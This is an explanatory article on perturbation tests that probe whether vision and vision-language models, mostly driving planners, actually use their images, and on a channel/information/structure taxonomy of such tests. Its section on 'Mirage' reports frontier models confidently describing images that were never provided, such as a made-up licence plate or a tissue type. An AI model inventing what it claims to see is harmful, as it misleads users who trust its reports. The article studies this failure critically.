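# Classifying image perturbations by what they disrupt: channel, information and structure tests of vision models

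## What does a perturbation test ask of a vision model?

In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes an image in a deliberate, exactly described way, runs a computer-vision model on both the original and the altered version, and compares the outputs. Engineers use such tests to check that a model still works in fog or with a noisy camera. Researchers also use them to find out which properties of the image the output depends on, because a model can score well without using the image the way its users assume.

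A typical driving model takes in camera images together with the car's own speed, heading and recent motion (its *ego state*) and predicts the car's path for the next few seconds. On nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore, the usual measure of error is the distance in metres between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. A small distance doesn't prove that the model uses the images. If the car was travelling in a straight line at 40 km/h, a model given that speed could stay within half a metre of the driver's path without the camera, just by predicting that the car would continue straight ahead at 11 metres per second.

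In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small planning network with no camera input. It received only 21 numbers, which gave the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its paths were about as close to the human driver's as those of camera-based planners, though it collided slightly more often than the best of them. Zhai and colleagues call it an impractical toy. It did well because a planner can score well on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's motion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, classed 73.9% of the data as straight driving.

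### Changing one thing

A vision model computes an output *a* = *f*(*I*, *S*) from an image *I* and all its other inputs, *S*. A perturbation test replaces *I* with an altered image *I′*, keeps *S* and the model's weights fixed, and computes *a′* = *f*(*I′*, *S*). Because only the image differs, any difference between *a* and *a′* comes from the change to the image. *Reliance* here means the extent to which the output depends causally on a given property of the input.

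Holding everything else fixed takes effort. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) tests whether driving models react to a person standing in the road. It starts from a real recorded scene, places a computer-rendered pedestrian on the path the car actually drove, and alters only the pixels of the pedestrian and the shadow, consistently across camera views and earlier frames. Regenerating the whole picture with an image generator would also have slightly changed the road surface and the light, and any change in the model's path could have come from those differences.

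The scoring follows the same logic. The model plans one path from the original scene and one from the edited scene, and Theodoridis and colleagues score both against the edited scene:

effect of the pedestrian = score(path planned with the pedestrian in view) − score(path planned without)

The path planned without the pedestrian in the model's input may run straight through that person. Its score therefore shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the pedestrian. This edit adds something to the image, whereas most perturbations destroy something, but the inference is the same.

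Randomness can spoil the comparison because many models sample their outputs, so two runs on the same image may differ. The size of that variation is the test's *noise floor*. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested the driving model Alpamayo R1 under sensor noise, fog and changed lighting. They reset the random seed to the same value before the clean run and the damaged run.

A perturbation test can also compare either the scores with and without the perturbation, each measured against the correct answer, or the two outputs directly. These comparisons can disagree, because some paths move towards the human driver's and others away from it, and these changes can cancel out in the average. A score that barely changes is therefore weak evidence that the image did not matter. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj darkened the images, the average error grew by only 0.05 m, yet about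 half of the individual paths moved by more than 5 m. By their formula, that 5 m accumulates over all 64 points of a path and comes to roughly 0.6 m per point, which is still far more than 0.05 m.

### Robustness and reliance

The same operations serve two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. A robustness test measures whether a model still performs well on damaged images. The damage should resemble what a camera will meet in use, which is why Priyadershi and Frtunikj chose fog and glare, and a small drop in performance is a good result. A reliance test is meant to find out which properties of the image the model was using. The damage should therefore be selective, though it need not be realistic, and a small drop may mean that the model never used the damaged property.

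The metrics show how directly the two readings collide. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, grade driving models by

(average path error on corrupted input ÷ average path error on clean input) × (1 + share of unusable outputs)

where lower is better and 100% means that the corruption changed nothing. A planner with its cameras unplugged would score exactly 100%. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *See First, Answer Later*, compute a very similar ratio for a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and produces text. They divide accuracy on damaged images by accuracy on clean ones. For them a *lower* retained share is the better result, as a sign that the model depends on real visual input, although the heading of their table is "Robustness under image corruption". One of their two question sets is GQA, a general set of questions about images. *Self-Captioning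 Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) uses GQA as well, and there stability under image corruption is the goal.

A paper sometimes gives both readings in one paragraph. Li and colleagues fed blank images to a version of VAD, a camera-based planner, and it produced nearly the same paths as before. They describe its "remarkable robustness" to changes in the image, then warn that a planner so sensitive to ego state carries considerable safety risks. Liao and colleagues later tested a different variant and credited VAD with strong robustness in path error. Path error alone could not show whether this variant was ignoring the image, but its collision rate rose under corruption, so its robustness is not simply blindness.

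*UMM-JEPA* (2026), a paper on training VLMs, reports an experiment that blanked half of the image patches in 300 test questions. The newly trained model lost 7.3 percentage points of accuracy and the baseline lost 2.3. The larger drop could mean that the new model relies more on what is in the picture, or equally that it copes worse with missing pixels. Because of this ambiguity, the paper puts the result in an appendix with a warning.

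A small drop in accuracy can also result from how the test is written and graded. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that VLMs answered driving questions about as well with no image as with one, and traced much of this apparent resilience to the questions and the grading. In the question set they started from, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next move. A model that has learned to favour that answer loses little accuracy on these questions without the image.

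A single perturbation rarely decides between these explanations, so experimenters combine several. One approach is to vary the severity of the damage. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) argues that if accuracy depends on fine visual detail, it should fall in proportion to that severity. Another approach is to leave the image intact and disturb a competing input. Li and colleagues multiplied the car's reported speed by 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and in one case set it to an unrealistic 100 m/s. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the model a false hint about the car's speed, which the model could in principle check against the video frames. If the output follows the false number, the model was using that number in place of the image.

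### From pixels to an answer or an action

A modern model processes an image in stages, and the same damage means different things at different stages.

The model cuts the image, a grid of pixels, into small patches. A *vision encoder*, itself a neural network, turns the patches into numerical vectors called *visual tokens*, each of which usually belongs to one patch. The encoder in the *UMM-JEPA* experiments has 24 layers. The tokens exchange information in each layer, so by the end the token for a car's wheel also carries information about the car around it. A small connecting module then converts the visual tokens into the format of a language model, which processes them together with the tokens of the user's text and writes an answer. Information can get lost at any of these steps, so *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tests the encoder, the connecting module and the final response separately.

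Both the encoder and the language model are usually transformers, networks that combine information across tokens through a mechanism called *attention*. Attention on its own has little information about where in the picture a token came from, so a separate signal, the *positional encoding*, supplies it. Because content and position are separate, an experimenter can scramble one without changing the other.

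The path offers several places to intervene:

- At the pixels, one can replace the image with noise, blur it, or substitute a picture from another question. In the substitution test in *UMM-JEPA*, the wrong picture is first resized to match the original. Otherwise the number of visual tokens would change along with the content.
- At the patches, one can blank a random share before the encoder receives them, using the same random selection for every model under comparison.
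- After the encoder, one can discard visual tokens (*token pruning*) or rearrange them (*token shuffling*). The encoder has by then processed an intact image, so the surviving tokens may still hold information about the missing ones. Discarding half the tokens is not the same as hiding half the picture.
- At the positional encoding, one can give tokens the wrong locations without touching their content.
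- Inside the language model, one can cut the connection between text and image. The *UMM-JEPA* experiment does this by setting the attention scores from text tokens to visual tokens to minus infinity in all layers above a chosen one, which turns the corresponding attention weights into zeros. Text tokens may already have picked up visual information in the layers below, so the cut measures only late retrieval.

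All of these interventions measure the effect on the output. If the output does not change, the model may still have encoded the damaged property. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) makes this objection to earlier driving studies, whose results do not distinguish between visual evidence that was missing inside the model and evidence that was present but did not influence the path.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) keeps most of this pipeline but outputs an action. *RT-2* (2023) describes an early recipe for robots, which trains a pretrained VLM further on robot data and writes the actions as text tokens. Many driving VLAs now use a dedicated module to produce the path instead. Alpamayo R1 takes several camera views and the car's recent motion, and outputs a written explanation and 64 path points covering 6.4 seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that driving VLAs may also receive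 a route or a language instruction. Each extra input gives the model another way to produce a plausible path without using the camera.

How the test grades the action also matters. In *open-loop* evaluation, the model predicts a path for a recorded scene and the grader compares it with what the human driver did. The model then receives the next recorded image, whatever path it predicted. In *closed-loop* evaluation, usually in a simulator, the car follows the model's plan, so the plan affects what the model sees next, and other road users may react. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two, because recorded data are real, while simulators differ from the real world in appearance and behaviour.

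Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation also differ in how much visual information a perturbation test removes. In open-loop evaluation, the ego state comes from a human driver who was watching the road. If that driver had begun to brake for a cyclist, the falling speed is already in the model's input, and blanking the image does not remove it. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's own driving produces the recent motion after the start, so the ego state no longer carries information about what a human driver saw.

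### Where the three levels come from

Noise, pruning and shuffling damage different aspects of an image. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026, accepted at ITSC 2026), He, Lu and colleagues propose sorting such perturbations into three levels. The *channel* level concerns the visual signal as a whole, the *information* level concerns the amount of meaningful detail, and the *structure* level concerns spatial arrangement.

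He et al. criticize existing work for the reasons given above. Tests with noise and bad weather measure how far performance falls but not what vision contributed, and earlier studies seldom separated the loss of the signal from the loss of detail or layout. He et al. designed their framework for driving VLAs and tested it on only one. However, the framework doesn't assume a particular architecture, and most of the operations it classifies also apply to a model that answers questions about photographs.

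## How are the channel, information and structure levels defined?

He and colleagues start from the formula *a* = *f*(*I*, *S*) given above. Since a perturbation operator *T* can act on either the image or the visual tokens, they write *V* for both. The operator turns *V* into a damaged version *V′*, and the model then computes *f*(*V′*, *S*). He and colleagues sort the operators into three levels:

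- *Channel-level* operators act on the image. By the formal definition, they change pixel statistics "without altering semantic layout".
- *Information-level* operators act on the image or on the tokens. They reduce the amount of meaningful content but keep the coarse spatial structure.
- *Structure-level* operators act only on the tokens. They break up the spatial arrangement but keep the local content.

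### The dependency measure

He and colleagues measure the effect of an operator as a relative change in score:

*D*(*T*) = (perturbed score − clean score) ÷ |clean score|

The score is the benchmark's own, computed over the whole test set, so whether a positive *D* means better or worse depends on the benchmark. On nuScenes the score is the path error in metres, so a positive *D* means that the model got worse. He and colleagues also use NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test that simulates dangerous situations from nuScenes data. Higher NeuroNCAP scores are better, so there a negative *D* means that the model got worse. *Impromptu VLA* (Chi, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the driving model, gives the NeuroNCAP formula. A run earns 5 points if there is no collision and 4 × max(0, 1 − *v*ᵢ/*v*ᵣ) otherwise, where *v*ᵢ is the impact speed and *v*ᵣ is what the impact speed would have been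 if the car had done nothing. A car that halves its impact speed gets 2 points. He and colleagues add a stricter rule that gives a score of zero for leaving the drivable area.

If the path error rises from 0.30 m to 0.33 m, *D* is +10%. If the NeuroNCAP score falls from 2.0 to 1.8, *D* is −10%. Both results are worse, but the percentages are hard to compare because an error can grow without limit, while a score cannot fall by more than 100%.

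The relative loss also depends on the denominator. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, tested models that answer questions about images by giving them the image from a different test question. They divided the lost accuracy either by the clean accuracy, much as *D* does, or by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If the most common answer is right 60% of the time and the wrong image lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the loss is 12.5% of the clean accuracy but 25% of the gap. Gat and colleagues recommend the gap for comparing different tasks, since even a small loss may be significant on an easy task.

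Driving has the same problem, because a planner without a camera already does well on nuScenes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a ratio that accounts for this. The experiment erases the object cited in the model's reasoning as the reason for its action, then divides the resulting shift in the path by the shift from blanking the camera. If blanking moves the path by 2 m and erasing a parked car moves it by 0.5 m, the car has a quarter of the effect of the whole view. *D* on its own has no such reference. A *D* of 2% after shuffling could mean that the model doesn't use layout or that it barely uses the image at all, so it has to be compared with the *D* for image removal.

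### The eight operators

| Operator | Level | Where it acts | What it does | What it should preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian replacement | Channel | Image | Substitutes random noise | Image size, low-level statistics |
| Image removal | Channel | Image | Omits the image | The text prompt |
| Downsampling, then upsampling | Information | Image | Removes fine detail | Image size, coarse layout |
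| Random pruning | Information | Tokens, before they meet the text | Discards a random share | Coarse layout |
| FastV pruning | Information | Tokens, inside the language model | Discards the tokens that receive least attention | The most important tokens |
| Global shuffling | Structure | Token contents | Redistributes them over the positions | Every token, the position indices |
| Positional shuffling | Structure | Position indices | Redistributes them over the tokens | Token contents and their sequence |
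| Block-wise shuffling | Structure | Groups of neighbouring tokens | Moves each group as a unit | The arrangement inside each group |

At every time step, the model that He and colleagues tested receives one front-view image and a text prompt containing the ego state and the previous three seconds of motion.

The driving model is a version of Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder cuts an image into patches 14 pixels wide, and a connecting module merges four neighbouring patches into one visual token. A full-resolution nuScenes image of 1600 × 900 pixels therefore becomes about 57 × 32 = 1,824 tokens. Gaussian replacement keeps the same number of tokens, but image removal leaves none, so it changes the format of the input as well as its content.

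de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, divide this kind of test more finely. They use a uniform grey image to find out whether the model reads the image at all, random noise to find out whether it uses any content, and another frame from the same scenario to find out whether it uses this particular frame. A condition with no image shows whether the text prompt is enough by itself.

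The same percentage can mean very different amounts of damage for different information-level operators. Pruning by 90% leaves 10% of the tokens, or about 182 of 1,824. Downsampling shrinks both sides of the image, so if 90% is the reduction in each side's length, 1% of the pixels remain.

Random pruning discards tokens before the language model combines them with the text. FastV, as described in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), passes all tokens through the first *K* layers of the language model, ranks the image tokens by the average attention they receive from other tokens, and drops the lowest-ranked share from the remaining layers. By then, later tokens may already have picked up information from the dropped ones. The two operators are the same only when *K* = 0 and the ranking is random.

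FastV may also fail to keep the coarse layout. *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 8,910 test samples, FastV kept tokens near the end of the sequence far more often than others. Models usually list image tokens row by row from the top, so a driving model with this bias would lose more of the upper part of the image, where traffic lights often are. Random pruning keeps tokens spread evenly across the image, so it fits the definition of the information level better than FastV does.

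Global and positional shuffling can produce the same false pairings of content and position, but in a different order. Take an image with two tokens, a car on the left and a tree on the right. Global shuffling moves the contents and produces the sequence tree-left, car-right. Positional shuffling moves the position labels and produces car-right, tree-left. A model that treated its tokens as an unordered set would process both sequences identically. Order matters in most VLMs because they use *causal masking*, which lets each token draw only on those before it. As *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, this means that visual tokens, which usually come before the question, cannot take it into account. It also means that the tree can draw on the car after positional shuffling but not after global shuffling. If the experimenter draws the permutations in the same way for both operators, any difference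 between their average effects must therefore come from the order of the sequence.

Block-wise shuffling is tested at two block sizes, block-4 and block-8. It is unclear from the labels whether the number is the total number of tokens in a block or the number along one side.

### Where the definitions and the operators disagree

The formal definition of the channel level does not fit either of its operators. Replacing a street scene with noise destroys its semantic layout, and He and colleagues themselves write that Gaussian replacement "removes semantic content". Even the low-level statistics survive only in part. Independent noise can match a photograph's average brightness and contrast, but it lacks the usual similarity between neighbouring pixels. A conversion to greyscale or a moderate change in brightness would fit the definition much better, because it alters the pixel values but leaves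 every object in place.

Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues say that channel-level operators alter or remove the visual signal. This looser definition covers both noise and removal, and is the useful sense of "channel level". The choice of definition affects how to interpret the results. They conclude from their channel-level tests that "low-level pixel fidelity alone is not dominant", but the tests removed the whole scene. If a model drives about as well without the scene, it hardly needs the picture, which is a much stronger finding than insensitivity to pixel quality.

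The levels also differ in the stage at which the damage occurs. Channel-level operators act only before the encoder and structure-level operators only after it, so a difference between their effects could come from the kind of damage or from the stage. This is partly by design, since He and colleagues want the levels to reflect successive stages of processing. But restricting each level to one stage excludes operations that otherwise fit. For example, *Visual Jigsaw Post-Training Improves MLLMs* (2025) describes a training task in which a photograph is cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled, and the model has to give the original order of the pieces. Shuffling breaks the spatial arrangement and keeps the local content, as the structure level requires, but it doesn't qualify because it changes the pixels before they reach the encoder.

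What "local content" means depends on whether the damage is done before or after the encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, 28 of the 32 layers let a patch exchange information only within a window of 8 × 8 patches, but the other four connect the whole image. A token moved after the encoder can therefore carry information about distant parts of the scene, while a piece of a photograph carries only what is inside its own edges. Separating the effect of the kind of damage from the effect of the stage would require running each kind at both stages, for instance by also shuffling patches in the pixels and replacing the encoder's tokens with noise.

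### A criterion based on what one can recover

One could separate the levels more exactly by how much of the original *V* can be recovered from the damaged *V′*, although He and colleagues do not propose this.

- *Replacement* makes *V′* independent of the scene, so nothing is recoverable.
- *Reduction* maps many different scenes to the same *V′*. One can narrow down the original but not identify it.
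- *Shuffling* is reversible for anyone who knows the permutation.

This criterion does not depend on the stage. It also explains why later processing in the model cannot make up for replacement or reduction, because computation cannot add information about the scene that *V′* no longer contains. A model can still use its training or the ego state to guess what is missing.

Similar distinctions exist in other fields. Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, study ways of disguising images for privacy. They separate obfuscation, such as blur, which irreversibly alters an image, from encryption, such as shuffling image blocks, which can be reversed with a key. Lu, Yu and Lo (2025), in *SFBD-OMNI*, ask when a whole collection of clean images can be reconstructed from damaged ones. This is impossible if the operator always outputs a white patch. *Learning in the Presence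 of Corruption* (2015) uses the term "reconstructible" for a related property of damaged training data.

However, the statistics of a collection of images are easier to recover than any single image. Lu and colleagues note that if an operator blanks each pixel independently with some probability below 1, the damaged images still determine the statistics of the clean ones, because every pixel survives in some of them. The blanked pixels of any single image remain lost. A perturbation test concerns single images, so random blanking counts as reduction here.

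### The three operations on a 4 × 4 grid

Suppose an image has 16 patches in a 4 × 4 grid, and each patch shows either empty road or a vehicle, independently and with equal probability. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible scenes, so identifying one takes 16 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per patch.

Replacement means refilling the grid by tossing a coin for each patch. The result contains no information about the original scene, so all 65,536 scenes remain equally likely to be the original.

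Reduction by pruning discards eight random patches and leaves the others in place. The missing patches could have held any of 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so 256 scenes lead to the same input. Downsampling to a 2 × 2 grid averages each quarter of the image, so the input shows only how many vehicles each quarter contains. If every quarter contains one vehicle, each vehicle could be in any of four places, so 4⁴ = 256 scenes again lead to the same input.

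Shuffling moves all 16 patches at random. Anyone who knows the permutation can put them back and recover the scene completely, but a viewer who doesn't know it can only count the vehicles. One vehicle could have been in any of 16 places, and eight could have been in any of 12,870 arrangements.

| Operation | Bits about the scene that remain, on average (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Replacement | 0 |
| Discarding 8 of 16 patches | 8 |
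| Downsampling to 2 × 2 | 8.1 |
| Shuffling all patches, permutation unknown | 3.0 |
| Shuffling four 2 × 2 blocks, permutation unknown | 11.8 |
| Any shuffling, permutation known | 16 |

The levels therefore don't rank perturbations by severity. In this example, for an observer who doesn't know the permutation, a full shuffle is more damaging than discarding half the image, while moving four large blocks is much less damaging.

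With 16 patches that all look different, there are 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ possible orders, so an unknown shuffle adds at most log₂(16!) ≈ 44 bits of uncertainty. The actual figure is usually lower, partly because swapping identical patches changes nothing. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) uses handwritten digits cut into 4 × 4 pieces. Much of each picture is blank, so the median puzzle has 5,040 perfect solutions, which removes about 12 of the 44 bits. In photographs, the content also gives clues to the order, because the edge of a car in one piece continues in the next. Ranke and colleagues trained networks that solved such puzzles with high accuracy, whereas guessing would place 6.25% of the pieces in a 4 × 4 puzzle correctly.

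Tokens shuffled after the encoder may be harder to put back in order. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could read a token's original position from the encoder's early layers, but that this information was largely gone by the last layers. The experiments did not use Qwen2.5-VL, and a token may still contain information about its neighbours after its position can no longer be read.

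A model also does not necessarily benefit from information that is present in principle. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The message contains as much information as the plain text in the standard mathematical sense, but a reader with limited computing power can do almost nothing with it. They define *usable* information as the improvement in prediction that a given class of models can achieve with the data. Ranke and colleagues observed the difference between present and usable information when they scrambled the pixels within small blocks using a fixed secret key and trained networks to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the results. The networks did well when tested with the same key but fell towards chance with a different one.

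He and colleagues state that structure-level operators preserve "all information", which is true for someone who has the permutation. Their model does not receive the permutation and was not trained on shuffled tokens, so for the model a shuffle can be as destructive as an actual loss of information.

### Borderline cases

Occlusion, such as a black rectangle over part of an image, is a reduction, since many scenes could lie behind the rectangle. It fits He and colleagues' definition of the information level less well, because the rectangle removes even the coarse layout inside it and leaves every detail outside it. Reduction turns into replacement as the rectangle grows to cover the whole image, just as it does when pruning reaches 100%, so the boundary between the channel and information levels is one of degree. The number of lost bits is also a poor guide to importance, since covering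 one patch of the grid removes one bit of 16, but that patch may hold the only vehicle in the car's path.

A Gaussian blur is reversible in exact arithmetic. But image files round each brightness value to one of 256 levels, and a strong blur makes fine details fainter than the rounding. Different scenes can then produce the same file, so in practice blur is a reduction, close to downsampling.

Some colour changes are reductions and others are reversible. Greyscale conversion is a reduction, because many colourings produce the same grey image, although by He and colleagues' wording it would belong to the channel level. A moderate brightness change is reversible as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. Inverting all colours, as in a photographic negative, is fully reversible but moves nothing. Reversibility alone is therefore too broad a test for the structure level, and the operation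 must also change where things are.

A mirror reflection meets both conditions, since it moves every pixel outside the centre line and a second reflection restores the original. But it keeps neighbouring pixels together and swaps only left and right. Someone who doesn't know whether an image is mirrored lacks at most one bit of information, and part of that bit can be recovered from the image. In *Visual Chirality* (2020), Lin, Sun and colleagues trained networks to recognize mirrored Instagram photographs. Accuracy was 92%, or 80% with random cropping, which suppressed some traces of image compression. Lettering and shirt collars were among the clues. On a different photo collection, the same networks reached only 57% and 59%.

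Reflection also needs its own score, because a model that uses the image should turn the other way in a mirrored street. *D* compares the model's path with the original recording, so it would count this correct response as an error. De Curtò and colleagues instead check whether the model swaps its "left" and "right" decisions when they reflect a road scene. None of the six VLMs they tested did so reliably, and the best swapped them correctly in about 13% of the cases where the test applied.

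## What does removing or replacing the whole image show?

Removing the whole image is the most drastic channel-level perturbation. If a model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly with the images and 45% without them, then a score of 45% on that benchmark doesn't require images. This is a lower bound on the score achievable without images, since a better guesser might score 50% from the text alone. The result is also better evidence about the benchmark than about the model, because the model may well have used the images to answer those same questions when it had them.

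### Omitted, blank, noise and swapped images

An experimenter can leave the image out, or replace it with a blank picture, random noise or a picture of another scene. Each option removes the original scene but leaves different things in the input.

Omission leaves only an ordinary text prompt, although it may still mention "this X-ray".

A blank image keeps the visual tokens and their positions, so a model can still respond to it as an image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses a uniform grey at the mean of the colour channels, while other researchers use black. De Curtò and colleagues had the VLM Gemma 4 steer a simulated rover by selecting one of five commands every second. It output "stop" on 81.6% of the steps with the real camera view and on all 5,000 steps with a blank view. The blank view apparently led Gemma 4 to stop, which a prompt without any image might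 not have done.

Noise gives the tokens varied content, but it resembles no photograph. An odd answer may therefore be a reaction to an odd input.

A swapped image is a natural picture with the wrong content. It still has whatever the images in a dataset have in common, such as a road running towards the horizon. It also has its own correct answer, which may happen to match the original one, so a random swap mixes cases where the answer should change with cases where it shouldn't. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) separates these cases with two kinds of swap. If the question is about a collapsed lung and the original X-ray shows one, the same-label swap uses an X-ray of another patient with a collapsed lung, and the answer should stay the same. The opposite-label swap uses an X-ray of a patient without one, and the answer should change.

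Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, compared three of these substitutes directly. They tested seven VLMs on three sets of yes-or-no questions about medical images and averaged the results:

| Input | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 76.2% | 48.7% | 0.871 |
| No image | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0.790 |
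| Black image | 54.0% | 30.4% | 0.794 |
| Random other image from the same set | 56.0% | 29.4% | 0.901 |

Accuracy was similar, a few points above 50%, whether the image was omitted or replaced with a black or unrelated one. But the models answered "no" far more often when given a black or unrelated image, while omitting the image barely changed the share of "yes" answers. One plausible reason is that "no" is often correct for the replacement image, since a black rectangle shows no fracture. The models were also more confident with the wrong scan than with the right one.

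On other tasks, even accuracy depends on how the image is removed or replaced. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) includes a test of possessives on which GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty one and 26.6% with an unrelated one. Ovis2-4B, a much smaller model, showed the reverse order, with 2.3%, 7.0% and 31.2%. The larger Ovis2-8B scored 48.4% with no image and zero with either substitute. An experimenter who tested Ovis2-8B only with the empty image would therefore miss that it can answer nearly half the questions correctly when given no image.

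### Answers about images that are not there

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford, March 2026) showed how readily VLMs answer when no image is attached. The researchers wrote 200 questions about non-existent pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and called the set Phantom-0. They sent each question as plain text without further instructions and used GPT-5 to check the replies. A reply counted as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

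The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Asked about missing images, Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, while GPT-5 identified the tissue on a microscope slide as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat interfaces unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

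The type of substitute matters here too. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) counted how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered as if it had been given the right image. It did so for 73.9% of black images, 37.5% of wrong images from the same field and 23.7% of wrong images from a different field. Compared with human labels, the automated judge used for these figures overestimates the rates somewhat.

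A model that invents an image description may still answer incorrectly, so Asadi and colleagues also measured accuracy. They ran four models from 2025 (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5) on six benchmarks, three general and three medical, with and without the images. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so they referred to an image even when there was none. Their "mirage score" is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures describe the models of late 2025.

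The mirage score does not correct for random guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. In the yes-or-no experiment by Wu and colleagues, the models kept 54.4 ÷ 76.2 = 71% of their accuracy without an image, similar to the result in *Mirage*. Subtracting 50 points from both accuracies reduces this to 4.4 ÷ 26.2, or 17%. The same correction changes the *Mirage* results less. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is 71%, and 57% remains after subtracting the 20 points expected from random guessing, so GPT-5.1 clearly got some information from the text.

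The figures in *Mirage* are not entirely consistent. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the additional gain from images. But they also report that Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the MicroVQA questions (32.1%) correctly without images, and 68.8% with them. The images therefore added 36.7 points, more than the accuracy without them, and the mirage score is only 47%. The two statements may come from separate runs.

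They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, with all images removed. On held-out test questions, it outperformed every frontier VLM in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. But it had trained on 100,000 questions of the same style, and the radiologists presumably had not. Its score shows how well a model can answer the questions from their wording and structure alone, but not whether the VLMs used the same clues.

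*Mirage* also shows that the prompt affects accuracy without images. Benchmark designers often look for questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left out the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, silent omission gave higher accuracy in 23 of 30 subject categories, and the instruction to guess did so in five. They infer that the model has two modes, one cautious and one that exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark, but they did not look inside the model. A simpler explanation is that a model puts less effort into an answer when told to guess. Either way, a designer who relies on the instruction to guess will underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

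### Why training does not prevent this

Ahmed and colleagues derive the behaviour from the way developers train VLMs. Training lowers a loss that measures how improbable the model finds the correct answer *A*, given the question *Q* and the image *V*. The best model that uses the image reaches a loss of *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when one knows both. The best model that ignores the image reaches *H*(*A* | *Q*). The difference between them is

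*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of a yes-or-no question leaves both answers equally likely and the image settles the matter, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, it costs only 0.47 bits. Training on predictable questions therefore gives a model little reason to look.

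The second part of the argument is that ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with such inputs, and training doesn't reward it for declining to answer. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies the question.

### DriveBench and the most common answer

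Xie and colleagues built DriveBench to test VLMs on driving questions. It contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 question–answer pairs about other road users, their likely movements and the car's own plans and behaviour. They ran 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption from snow to data compression, and a setting they call "text-only". The models received fully black images in that last setting, so its results belong with the blank-image tests.

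DriveBench draws on the older question set in which "going straight" is so often the right answer. A model that read every image correctly, and answered "going straight" when the image was black, would only drop from 100% to 78.6% accuracy. It would look heavily dependent on guesswork even though it had used every image it received. With answers this skewed, the test can only weakly distinguish such a model from one that ignores the images.

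Xie and colleagues therefore rebalanced the answers for DriveBench. Even then, on three-option questions about what other road users were doing, four of seven models scored within 2.5 percentage points of their clean-image result when given black images. GPT-4o went from 59.0% to 59.5%. The questions still contained clues because they identified each object by camera and pixel position, and a vehicle at a certain spot in the rear camera's view is more likely to be doing some things than others.

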